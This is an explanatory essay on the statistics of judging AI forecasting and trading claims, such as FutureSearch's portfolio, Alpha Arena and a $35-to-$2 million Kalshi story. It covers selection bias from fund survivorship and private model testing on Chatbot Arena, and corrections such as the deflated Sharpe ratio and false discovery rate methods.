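The losses are somewhat better evidence than the gains, because trading costs explain part of them and will recur. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees in the first season, and Gemini, which made 238 trades, paid $1,331. But the 32 accounts in Season 1.5 all traded the same few assets in the same two weeks, so they provide much less evidence than 32 independent results would. They show that these models traded badly under those rules, but are weaker evidence of what a newer model with access to news could do.

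### Did FutureSearch beat the stock market by 25%?

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch says that it is beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one that should do equally well whether the market rises or falls. The founder adds that this could be luck. FutureSearch's published results contain most of the figures needed to check.

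On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch forecast the revenue, profit margin and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500 through 2035. It used the forecasts to build a simulated portfolio. Within each industry, the portfolio bet on the most undervalued company and against the half that looked worst value. In total, it held 51 bets on shares rising and 231 on shares falling. The results up to 10 August 2026 were as follows.

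| | FutureSearch portfolio | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| Annual volatility | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| Sharpe ratio, with a risk-free rate of zero | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Beta | 0.51 | 1 |
| Annual alpha | 10.9% | 0 |

The portfolio was ahead of the index by 4 points. The claimed 25% is closer to its total return than to its lead, although the lead may have been larger when the founder spoke. The portfolio also wasn't market-neutral in practice. Its beta of 0.51 means it tended to rise about half a percent when the market rose one percent, so part of its return came from a good year for shares.

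A Sharpe ratio of 1.45 needs 327 trading days to count as better than zero, and the record has about 254. Its PSR is 93%, but so is the index's over the same year, so passing this test wouldn't show any skill at picking stocks. If the benchmark is the index's ratio of 1.51, no length of record is enough, because the portfolio's ratio is lower. This comparison is slightly unfair to FutureSearch, because the proceeds of the portfolio's bets against shares fund its bets on them. Arguably, then, a risk-free rate should come off the index's return but not the portfolio's. With a rate of 4%, the index's ratio would drop to about 1.2.

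Alpha is the better measure here because it removes the part of the return that came from the market. Market movements account for 0.51 × 13.3, or 6.8 points, of the portfolio's volatility. That leaves √(14.5² − 6.8²), or 12.8 points, which is roughly the standard error of alpha after one year. The 95% interval for alpha runs from about −14% to +36%. If alpha and volatility stayed the same, the record would need to cover about 3.7 years to reach one-sided 95% confidence.

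The skewness and kurtosis of the daily returns are missing, so these calculations have to assume a normal distribution. The results also leave out commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against. Those costs could matter with 231 such bets.

FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* reports better results for the same portfolio a few months earlier, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an annual alpha of 21% as of May 2026. A ratio of 3.1 needs a record of only 74 trading days, and the portfolio had been running for about nine months, so it would have easily passed the test for length. Alpha of 21% a year comes to about 16 points over nine months, while 10.9% over the full year comes to 11, so the portfolio lost about 5 points in the last three months. Given its volatility, a change of 6 points in three months would be ordinary.

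All of these returns also come from one set of forecasts made on one day. Another year of data would show more precisely how those 282 bets turned out, but a new set of forecasts would be better evidence of whether FutureSearch can repeat the result.

*Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) tested an AI that made new forecasts every trading day. It searched the web, rated each of about 1,000 large US companies from −5 to 5, and put its money into the top 20. From April 2025 to January 2026, this portfolio returned about 50%, compared with 26% for the index of those companies. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.43, which requires a record of 118 trading days, and nine months contain more than that. Its alpha was 0.184% a day with a t-statistic of 2.46, so luck alone would rarely produce a result this good in a single test.

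This is considerably stronger evidence than FutureSearch's, but it leaves the size of the advantage very uncertain. The 95% interval for alpha runs from 0.04% to 0.33% a day, or about 9% to 83% a year. The AI made about 155,000 predictions, but they don't narrow this interval, because the test uses only one portfolio return per day. Chen and Pu also looked at other portfolios, including the lowest-rated stocks, which did no worse than the market. The t-statistic isn't adjusted for the number of portfolios they examined.

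### How many questions a forecasting contest needs

Forecasters can learn more quickly than investors, because one person or program can answer hundreds of questions at once. When an AI and its comparator answer the same questions, the natural measure is the difference between their Brier scores on each one. If those differences have standard deviation d, then detecting a true average gap g with 80% power, at the usual two-sided 5% level, takes

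n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d/g)²

independent questions. With d = 0.1 and g = 0.01, that is about 785. Halving the gap to 0.005 raises it to more than 3,100, and a gap of 0.001 would take about 78,500.

*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (FutureSearch, 2026) calls a gap of 0.01 between forecasting systems substantial, and often enough to decide whether to buy or sell in a prediction market. FutureSearch measured a lead of that size over Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,810 questions from its own benchmark, with a 95% interval of about ±0.003. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question, so about 330 questions would have been enough to detect a lead of that size.

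The standard deviation depends on how alike the two forecasters are. On a later version of the benchmark, with 2,386 questions, FutureSearch reports that its best system led Claude Opus 5 by 0.005 (p < 0.001). Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.6 Sol by the same amount, but that difference was not statistically significant. FutureSearch's system builds its answers partly from Claude Opus 5's forecasts, so the two tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, which makes a small gap easier to detect. An AI and a human expert are likely to differ more, so detecting a gap of the same size would take more questions.

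A season of the Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that many questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least 0.04. The first and ninth systems on FutureSearch's leaderboard are 0.033 apart, so a single Cup would often fail to distinguish the best system on that list from the worst.

Metaculus also runs two-week contests for bots, called MiniBench. In eleven of them between June and October 2026, FutureSearch's bot came first three times, but tenth once and seventeenth once. Anyone who saw only one of those contests could have badly misjudged how it compares with the other leading bots. Together, the eleven are good evidence that it is far better than the typical entrant, because it always finished in the top 6%, in fields of 111 to 407.

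### Bets that depend on the same event

All these formulas use the number of independent results, which is often smaller than it appears from the record. In Alpha Arena, for example, Claude bought bitcoin and then reconsidered the position 443 times over almost 16 hours, deciding each time to keep it. A log of the contest would show hundreds of decisions, but they were all about one bet and should count as one independent result.

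Partly related results carry more information than a single result but less than the same number of independent ones. If m results have the same variance and each pair has correlation r, they carry as much information about the average as m / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent results. Ten questions about one war, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 1.8 independent questions. A hundred questions split evenly among ten unrelated events like this count as 18. At that rate, a contest would need about 4,300 questions to match 785 independent ones.

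In a paired comparison, r is the correlation between the differences in score. If both forecasters expect a ceasefire and it fails, their errors largely cancel. But if one is consistently more doubtful about the ceasefire than the other, a single piece of news can determine which of them scores better on every related question.

FutureSearch's bets on prediction markets include many such groups. At least 24 of its 214 listed positions concern Iran or the Strait of Hormuz. Five were bets that average shipping through the strait would not rise above a set level before 1 May, 15 May, 1 June, 1 July and 1 August. All five won, but the August result guarantees the other four, because if traffic stayed below that level until August, it also stayed below it until each earlier date.

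Forecasts can also be related because they come from the same model. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a study by Steven Edwards, who had a language model choose stocks in the roles of 100 different investors. The combined portfolio returned 29.5% a year, with a statistically significant alpha of 9.65%. But its holdings were 92% the same as those the model chose when given no role, so the 100 roles amounted to little more than one investor. Edwards attributed the gains to the portfolio's preference for very large technology companies, which happened to do well during the test, rather than to skill at choosing stocks.

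Unequal stakes also reduce the effective number of bets, because one large win can outweigh dozens of small losses. By 11 August 2026, FutureSearch's paper portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi had gained 49.8% since February, while its paper portfolio on Polymarket, another prediction market, had lost 19.6% since April. About 53% of the settled bets in each portfolio had won. A separate Kalshi account, which had used real money since June, was up 5.9%, but none of its bets had been settled.

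The largest win on FutureSearch's list came from the election for mayor of Seoul. FutureSearch gave the favourite an 87% chance of winning, and the market price implied 90%, so FutureSearch paid 10 cents each for 29,566 contracts that would each pay a dollar if the favourite lost. By its own forecast, the bet had a 13% chance of winning and an expected profit of about $890. The favourite lost, and the bet made $26,609.

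## Count the attempts behind the record

FutureSearch published the Seoul bet in a list with its other 213 positions, so anyone can see how much that one upset contributed. Most track records don't include such a list. A trial is one attempt that someone could have reported, such as a strategy, a model version, a prompt or a season, and outsiders tend not to see the trials that go badly. Financial economists have measured how much this inflates the remaining results.

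### How losing funds disappear

Funds that do badly often close or merge into others, and a database of live funds then drops their whole history. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) uses numerical examples to show that this omission can make past returns seem to predict future ones.

Suppose 100 funds each toss a coin every year, beating the market by 20 points on heads and trailing it by 20 on tails, and any fund that trails closes at once. After two years about 25 are left, all of which won both years. An investor who saw only those funds would think that winners always repeat. But the bias depends on why funds close. If a fund closes only when it trails over the two years combined, about 75 survive. Half of the first-year winners won again, while all the surviving first-year losers won in the second year, so losing in the first year now seems to make a fund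 more likely to win in the second.

The second rule is closer to how US mutual funds close. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) found that leaving out dead funds weakened the evidence that good performance lasts. The omission also raised average returns, by 0.07% a year in one-year samples and by 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years, because a longer sample gives more funds time to drop out. A bias of 1% a year is nearly as large as the 1.25% spread in true annual alpha that Fama and French estimated. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) measured the bias by listing every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and following each one, through any mergers.

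Hedge funds have a further problem because their managers choose whether to report to a database. A manager who joins after a few good years can add the earlier results, which is called backfilling. *The Fix is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2017) cites Malkiel and Saha's estimate that backfilled returns average 7.3 percentage points a year more than later ones. If two of a fund's six years are backfilled, a gap of that size raises its average by 7.3 × 2/6, or about 2.4 points a year.

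Researchers usually tried to correct for this by deleting the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's record. Jorion and Schwarz found that 40% of funds had backfilled more than 24 months, and that deleting 24 months reduced the share of backfilled returns by only 28%. They recommend deleting all returns from before the fund joined the database.

Fund companies can also start several funds privately and later open some of them to the public, keeping their earlier records. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in this incubation period beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, and that the advantage disappeared once they opened. Jorion and Schwarz report that 23% of the US stock funds in Evans's study had been incubated.

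An article from the Darden School of Business describes one of Evans's examples, an investment firm that incubated about a dozen funds. One of them returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into it, but its public performance was mediocre. If the managers of a dozen funds have no skill and the funds' results are independent, the chance that at least one fund lands in the top tenth of all funds is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

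Subsidies, as well as luck, can make an incubated record misleading. *Star Creation* points out that some companies subsidise funds during incubation and stop afterwards. *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) found that many of the funds companies opened had done badly in private, and that companies often opened these because funds of that type attract a lot of money anyway. So if a company tried 12 funds, the one on sale didn't necessarily have the best record.

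### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

AI developers can do much the same with versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests, ignoring ties.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had been testing many unreleased versions of their models on the site at once and did not have to publish the scores. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete there.

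To count the private versions, Singh and colleagues sampled the site's contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They traced 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and found another 16 Meta models on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. They traced 10 to Google and none to academic labs.

These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' replies about who developed them. One test model named Amazon in only three replies, and some of the site's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that Cohere's research arm corrected its figures for Google after publication. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so we know Meta had 27 chances to pick a lucky one but not how much it gained.

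Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to estimate the possible gain, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, publishing the best of 20 differing versions raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper is inconsistent with this result, giving about 100 points for only ten versions.

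LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the site's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the error margins of the two identical copies overlap. That doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish either score will publish the higher one.

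LMArena's own simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It used identical versions, for which any gain is luck. Singh and colleagues' formula gives about 18 points for the same case, so the two sides' calculations are closer than their positions. The 50-point figure applies to versions that really differ. LMArena's operators argue in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that finding the best of those versions is "part of a benchmark's job".

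An example in Singh and colleagues' appendix supports the operators on this point. It assumes a standard deviation of 20 points for the versions' true scores and 6.3 points for the luck in 3,000 votes. True differences then account for 20² / (20² + 6.3²), or 91%, of the variation in measured scores, so about 91% of the winner's lead over the average version should remain in a fresh set of votes. But the 20 points are assumed, and only Meta and the site's operators have the scores that would show how much Meta's 27 versions differed.

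Even a real gain can mislead someone comparing companies. If one company enters the best of 20 versions and another enters its only version, the ranking depends partly on how many versions each one tried. The version picked from the 20 is also the one Arena's voters liked most, and it may not be the best at anything else.

Customers benefit from the choice only if they get the version that won, and with Llama 4 they didn't. The leaderboard's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model listed there had been customised to appeal to human voters, and then added the public version (quoted in Willison, 2025).

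The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, a score from anonymous testing is preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its release, which should remove most of the luck. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

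But developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a developer can test, for example to three at a time, but the 2026 policy does neither. Readers of the leaderboard still can't tell how many versions a developer tried before the one listed.

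### From $35 to $2 million

Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Preseen's founder told him the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander calls this a 100,000-fold gain, but $2 million is about 57,143 times $35. The result is still extraordinary, and we can calculate a limit on how likely it was to happen by luck.

At fair odds, the price of every contract matches the true probability that it pays out, so no bet changes the bettor's expected balance. Someone who starts with $35 and adds nothing still has an expected balance of $35 after any number of bets. Let p be the chance that the balance ever reaches $2 million, and suppose that the bettor stops there. Reaching the target contributes p × $2 million to the expected balance. All other outcomes contribute zero or more, because the account can't go below zero. Therefore

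p × 2,000,000 ≤ 35,

and p is at most 1 in 57,143.

This limit applies to every betting strategy. A bettor who stakes everything on even-money bets, for example, needs 16 wins in a row to pass $2 million, a 1 in 65,536 chance. Fees make reaching that amount even less likely, because they reduce the expected balance with every bet.

Other people's attempts matter too, since Alexander would probably have heard a similar story from whichever bettor had succeeded. The chance that at least one of N bettors succeeds by luck is at most N / 57,143, even if they all bet on the same events. Raising that chance to 5% would take at least 2,857 bettors. Nearly all of them would have to gamble about as boldly as possible, because spreading money over many small bets gives a far lower chance of multiplying it this much. A market with a million customers could produce up to 17 such fortunes by luck, but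 only if most of its customers repeatedly risked everything.

Pure luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't cover other explanations, so the odds that the AI forecasts well aren't 57,142 to 1. Exaggerated stories about money, for instance, are much more common than 1 in 57,143. Alexander writes that he believes the founder, but the essay includes no account records.

Later deposits would change the result the most. If the founder added money along the way, the limit depends on the total paid in.

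| Total paid in | Multiple needed to reach $2 million | Highest chance at fair odds |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | 57,143 | 1 in 57,143 |
| $1,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $20,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $200,000 | 10 | 1 in 10 |

The same applies to restarts. A bettor who loses $35 99 times and succeeds on the hundredth try has paid in $3,500, so the limit is 1 in 571. The full history of every account the founder used would settle both questions.

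The cost of the forecasts also needs checking. FutureSearch charged Alexander about $8 for one forecast. If Preseen's forecasts cost a similar amount, the first five would have cost more than the original stake, and $2 million in winnings would overstate the profit.

If the account is genuine and $35 is all that anyone paid in, the AI almost certainly had some advantage, but not necessarily better judgement about the future than an expert's. Growing the money 57,143-fold in seven months takes an average gain of about 5.3% a day. A fast program could earn that on a small balance by finding prices that don't yet reflect the news. Alexander similarly suggests that a person might need hours to find and analyse one mispriced market, and could bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

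Preseen's contest results are consistent with this kind of advantage but don't prove it. Its bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, while one of its entries ranked fortieth in the general Metaculus Cup, where speed matters less.

Luck may also have helped. A bettor who wins 60% of even-money bets has a real edge, but would win 16 in a row only about once in 3,500 tries. The final balance can't show how much of it came from the edge and how much from luck.

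Alexander asked the founder whether the AI could multiply its money that much again over the next seven months. The founder said no, because Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money, the AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. So by the founder's account, much of this result is no longer evidence of what the AI can earn.

### When nobody discloses the number of attempts

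The simplest approach is to ask for a log of every version, prompt, account or contest that could have produced the claim, including those the developer abandoned, with each one's start date and result. Start dates matter because an attempt logged only after it succeeded is no better than a backfilled return. A public register of runs would make such logs routine, but until one exists, readers will often have no log to check.

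Failed attempts sometimes leave traces. Hedge fund databases usually number funds in the order they join, so Jorion and Schwarz used these numbers to work out missing joining dates. Model names can be just as informative. The private models that Singh and colleagues found included three from Amazon whose names ended in v1, v2 and v3.

Timing can also suggest that a developer tested several versions. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Gemini version took the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues think such a quick return is unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once. Counting attempts from the traces they leave usually gives a minimum, since some leave no trace.

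The next step is to estimate how many of the attempts were effectively independent. This depends on whether they shared the same luck, not on whether the models were alike. Cohere's two identical copies had the same skill, but different visitors voted on them, so they were two chances of a lucky score. The 100 investor roles in Edwards's stock-picking study chose almost the same shares, so they gave the model little more than one chance.

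A practical way to estimate the number of independent attempts is to group those whose results rise and fall together. The number of groups is a rough lower estimate, and the total number of attempts is an upper one. With full data, a better method is to simulate all the attempts with their skill removed, as Fama and French did for funds, because this preserves any luck the attempts shared.

If the number remains unknown, a reader can still work out how many attempts would make the result unremarkable. Suppose that a single attempt without skill has probability p of doing this well. The number of independent attempts that gives an even chance of at least one such result is

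n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

The table applies this to four results.

| Result | Chance in one attempt without skill | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the best Alpha Arena model partway through the first season | 10% | 7 |
| The alpha in Chen and Pu's stock-picking test | 0.7% | About 100 |
| Beating the market ten years running | 1 in 1,024 | About 710 |
| Turning $35 into $2 million | At most 1 in 57,143 | At least 39,600 |

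Alpha Arena had six models. If each had a 10% chance of doing this well by luck, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, so the leader's early gains were little evidence of skill. A developer can test 100 prompts for a stock-picking AI on past prices in an afternoon, so 100 attempts is a small number. Chen and Pu's AI had to make new forecasts each day for nine months, which makes 100 separate attempts much less likely, though it is still easy to analyse the same forecasts in several ways. It is hard to imagine that the Kalshi account was one of 39,600 all-or-nothing gamblers, and a reader would learn more from its deposit history than from looking for the others.

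## Discount a result chosen as the best of many

With even a rough count of the attempts behind a record, a reader can estimate how good the best one would look if none of them had any advantage. Suppose 20 companies each test a diagnostic program on a separate set of 100 scans, and every program has a true accuracy of 75%. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 83%. On its own, that score would count as significantly better than specialists who get 75%.

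### How good the luckiest attempt looks

Each of N independent trading strategies with no skill has a measured Sharpe ratio that is due to luck and drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The best of these ratios can be measured in units of their standard deviation, here called the spread.

Let α be the level that each of N strategies has a 1 in N chance of exceeding, so that on average one does. Let α + β be the higher level that on average only 1/e strategies exceed, where e is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, α is 2.33 and α + β is 2.68, so β is 0.35. In the tail of a normal distribution, each further step of β divides the expected number of strategies above the level by roughly e again, so on average about e^(−x) strategies exceed α + xβ.

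When many independent strategies each have a small chance of passing a level, the chance that none does is about e to the power of minus the expected number. So the best ratio stays below α + xβ with probability exp(−e^(−x)). This is the Gumbel distribution, in which x averages 0.577, a number known as the Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ. The best ratio therefore averages α + γβ, or

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)),

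where Φ⁻¹(p) is the level that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Bailey and López de Prado use this approximation in the deflated Sharpe ratio. An unskilled strategy's annual ratio has a standard error of about 1 after one year and 0.45 after five, which gives the last two columns of the table.

| Strategies tried | Average best, in units of the spread | Annual Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Annual Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
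|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate that the best of 45 unskilled strategies will, on average, have a Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years. They also generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, trying 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, direction and the loss at which to exit. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although the prices were unpredictable. Someone who didn't know about the search would have calculated a p-value below 1%.

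If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the best would have had an average ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is typical of the best of only 100 independent strategies. Many of the rules differed by one day, so they made nearly the same trades.

The best result expected from luck alone rises slowly as the number of attempts grows, so a rough count is often good enough. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, logged 545 trials before evaluating its main strategies on 139 days of returns. With that many trials, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck is 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, far above anything the strategies achieved. The log later grew to 1,620 trials, but nearly tripling the count raises that figure for the same 139 days by only about 10%.

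### Building the deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with a higher benchmark. Instead of zero, the best strategy has to beat

SR₀ = √V × E[max],

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated ratio is then

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) / (standard error of SR)].

The standard error is the same as in the probabilistic ratio, so it still accounts for skewness and kurtosis. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that their measured ratios would be roughly normally distributed around zero if nobody had skill, and that the log includes every trial.

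Suppose a developer tests 100 independent strategies on one year of normally distributed daily returns. Their annual ratios have a spread of 1, and the best is 2. Dividing by √252 turns this into a daily ratio of 0.126, with a standard error of 1.004 / √251. Tested against zero, it gives

Φ(0.126 × √251 / 1.004) = Φ(1.99) ≈ 0.98.

The average best of 100 unskilled strategies is 2.53 a year, or 0.159 a day. Tested against that, the result is

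Φ[(0.126 − 0.159) × √251 / 1.004] = Φ(−0.53) ≈ 0.30.

As with the probabilistic ratio, neither number is the probability that the strategy has skill. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists the same misreading of p-values among five common errors. The 0.30 shows only that the result falls short of what luck would typically produce. More directly, the chance that at least one of 100 unskilled strategies would reach 2 is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

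The usual cutoff of 0.95 is stricter than a 5% false-alarm rate. In this example, the best strategy would need an annual ratio of about 4.2 to reach it, and 100 unskilled strategies produce one that high only about 0.1% of the time. Requiring a ratio of 3.3 would be enough to keep false alarms to 5%. The cutoff is stricter because the formula divides by the standard error of a single strategy's ratio, which is about 1 here, while the best ratio of 100 varies by only about 0.43 from one search to the next.

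A low deflated Sharpe ratio therefore does not prove a lack of skill. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 rules for trading Pepsi shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423. The paper concludes that the search provides little evidence of an edge but does not rule one out.

AI systems can run such searches themselves. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes trading strategies and the software logs every one it tests. Across two language models and searches of up to 100 candidates, no strategy survived the full set of tests, which included deflation and data that the search had not used. Simple buy-and-hold benchmarks did pass the tests on unused data. Deflation corrects only for luck, so a strategy that Gencay planted, which used future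 prices, passed it easily with a Sharpe ratio of 35.

### Related trials and real differences

When the results of trials rise and fall together, picking the best one inflates the result less. Suppose every pair of unskilled strategies has correlation r. Each result is then the sum of a part that all the strategies share and a part of its own. Picking the best raises only the second part, so the average best result shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With 100 strategies and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2.53 to 1.79 standard errors.

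The spread between the strategies' measured ratios falls by the same factor, so a bar based on the observed spread already allows for this kind of correlation. Reducing N as well would count the correlation twice. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), for example, gives a formula under which these 100 strategies count as 3.9 effective trials. With N = 3.9, the bar would be about 1.0, which is much too low, even if it were based on the full standard error of a single strategy.

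Deflation also doesn't remove luck that the portfolios share. *VST* (2026) tested 852 portfolios from an automated search, and 47 of them cleared the bar. If all 852 had been unskilled and independent, fewer than one would have cleared it on average. This is evidence against pure independent luck, but related portfolios can all do well in the same good market.

Using the observed spread sets the bar too high when the strategies really differ in skill. The formula treats all of their variation as luck, so a few excellent strategies raise the bar for one another. A developer can also lower the bar by padding the log. If the developer with 100 strategies added 900 that never traded and recorded a ratio of zero for each, the spread would fall from 1 to 0.32. The bar would drop from 2.53 to 1.03 despite the higher count, and the deflated ratio would rise from 0.30 to 0.83.

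*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* avoids both problems by using the length of the record to calculate the spread that luck alone would produce. This sets the threshold too high for closely related strategies. A sensible check is to calculate the threshold twice, once with this spread and once with the observed spread. If the observed spread is well below what luck should produce, the trials are probably related or the log padded. If it is well above, some of the differences are probably real.

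Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, give an example that depends heavily on this choice. They write that a ratio of 1 over ten years falls below 95% confidence after only three independent trials. That would require the trials' ratios to have a spread of at least 0.56. Luck alone would give a spread of 0.32, at which it would take nine trials.

### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

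The simplest alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which works on p-values instead of Sharpe ratios. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1, and so limits the chance of even one false discovery. It needs only a p-value and the number of tests. It remains valid however the tests are related, although it can be much too strict when they are related. It suits a claim that would be harmful to get wrong, such as a company's announcement that its best model beats doctors.

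*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) converts p-values corrected for multiple attempts back into Sharpe ratios. For example, a strategy with a ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008. If it was the best of 200 independent attempts, the corrected p-value is 0.15. A strategy tested only once would have that p-value with a ratio of 0.32, so the discount, or "haircut", is nearly 60%.

Many investors halve the ratio of any backtest. Harvey and Liu show that this is too harsh on strong results and too lenient on weak ones. Assuming 50 attempts, their method cuts the ratio from 0.43 to 0.21 for a strategy of buying shares that are cheap relative to earnings, but only from 0.78 to 0.72 for one that bets on less volatile shares. These corrected ratios measure the strength of the evidence and are not estimates of what the strategies will earn.

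Someone choosing which of many AI systems to study further can tolerate a few mistakes. They can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. To apply it at 5%, they sort the N p-values from smallest to largest and compare the one at rank i with 0.05 × i/N. They then find the last one at or below its cutoff and count it, and all those ranked before it, as discoveries. The table applies this to ten invented p-values, each from a test of one AI system against experts.

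| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Neither |
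| 8 | 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

Six systems would pass at 5% without correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg, and two with Bonferroni. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the third system misses its own cutoff but passes because the fifth meets its cutoff. The method limits false positives to an average of 5% of accepted systems over many such lists, so it doesn't guarantee that all five are better than the experts.

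The procedure works if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works with any kind of dependence between tests. It divides every cutoff by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is 2.93 for ten tests. It would accept only the first system. Harvey and Liu prefer this version for finance. In their example of six p-values, it accepted four strategies and Bonferroni accepted only one, so neither method is always stricter.

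Both versions need the whole list at once, but an AI searching for strategies keeps producing new candidates. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) points to methods for a stream of tests. These start with a limited allowance for error, use some of it on each test, and regain some with each discovery.

### Resampling the whole search

White's reality check, published in 2000, tests the best strategy without assuming that returns are normally distributed or that trials are independent. It needs the full return history of every strategy. As in Fama and French's simulation of mutual funds, a researcher removes each strategy's average advantage over the benchmark and redraws the dates at random, using the same dates for every strategy. White's method draws the dates in blocks to preserve any links between one day's returns and the next day's. The p-value is the share of draws in which the best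 result is at least as good as the actual best result.

In *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, Pav (2019) considers the method robust but too slow for hundreds or thousands of strategies. The method tests only the best strategy, but *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes an extension by Romano and Wolf that identifies every strategy that beats the benchmark.

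White's test can be too cautious when the list includes bad strategies. Subtracting their average losses makes them look as good as the benchmark, and a volatile one can then have the best result in many of the draws. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes Hansen's superior predictive ability test as less conservative. Hansen's test divides each strategy's advantage by its standard error and gives much less influence to strategies that are clearly worse than the benchmark. It is the better choice for a search with complete records and many poor candidates.

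### A higher hurdle when nobody knows the count

Often no log of attempts exists, and the relevant attempts include those of other researchers. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) counted at least 316 factors that researchers had tested to explain differences in stock returns. They argued that a new factor should need a t-statistic of about 3 instead of the conventional 2. *Backtesting and Validation*, a set of course notes, also calls 2 too lenient given the number of published factors. *Finance Is Not Excused* cites a study by Hou, Xue and Zhang that re-examined 452 published patterns in stock returns and found that 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96 and 82% failed to reach 2.78.

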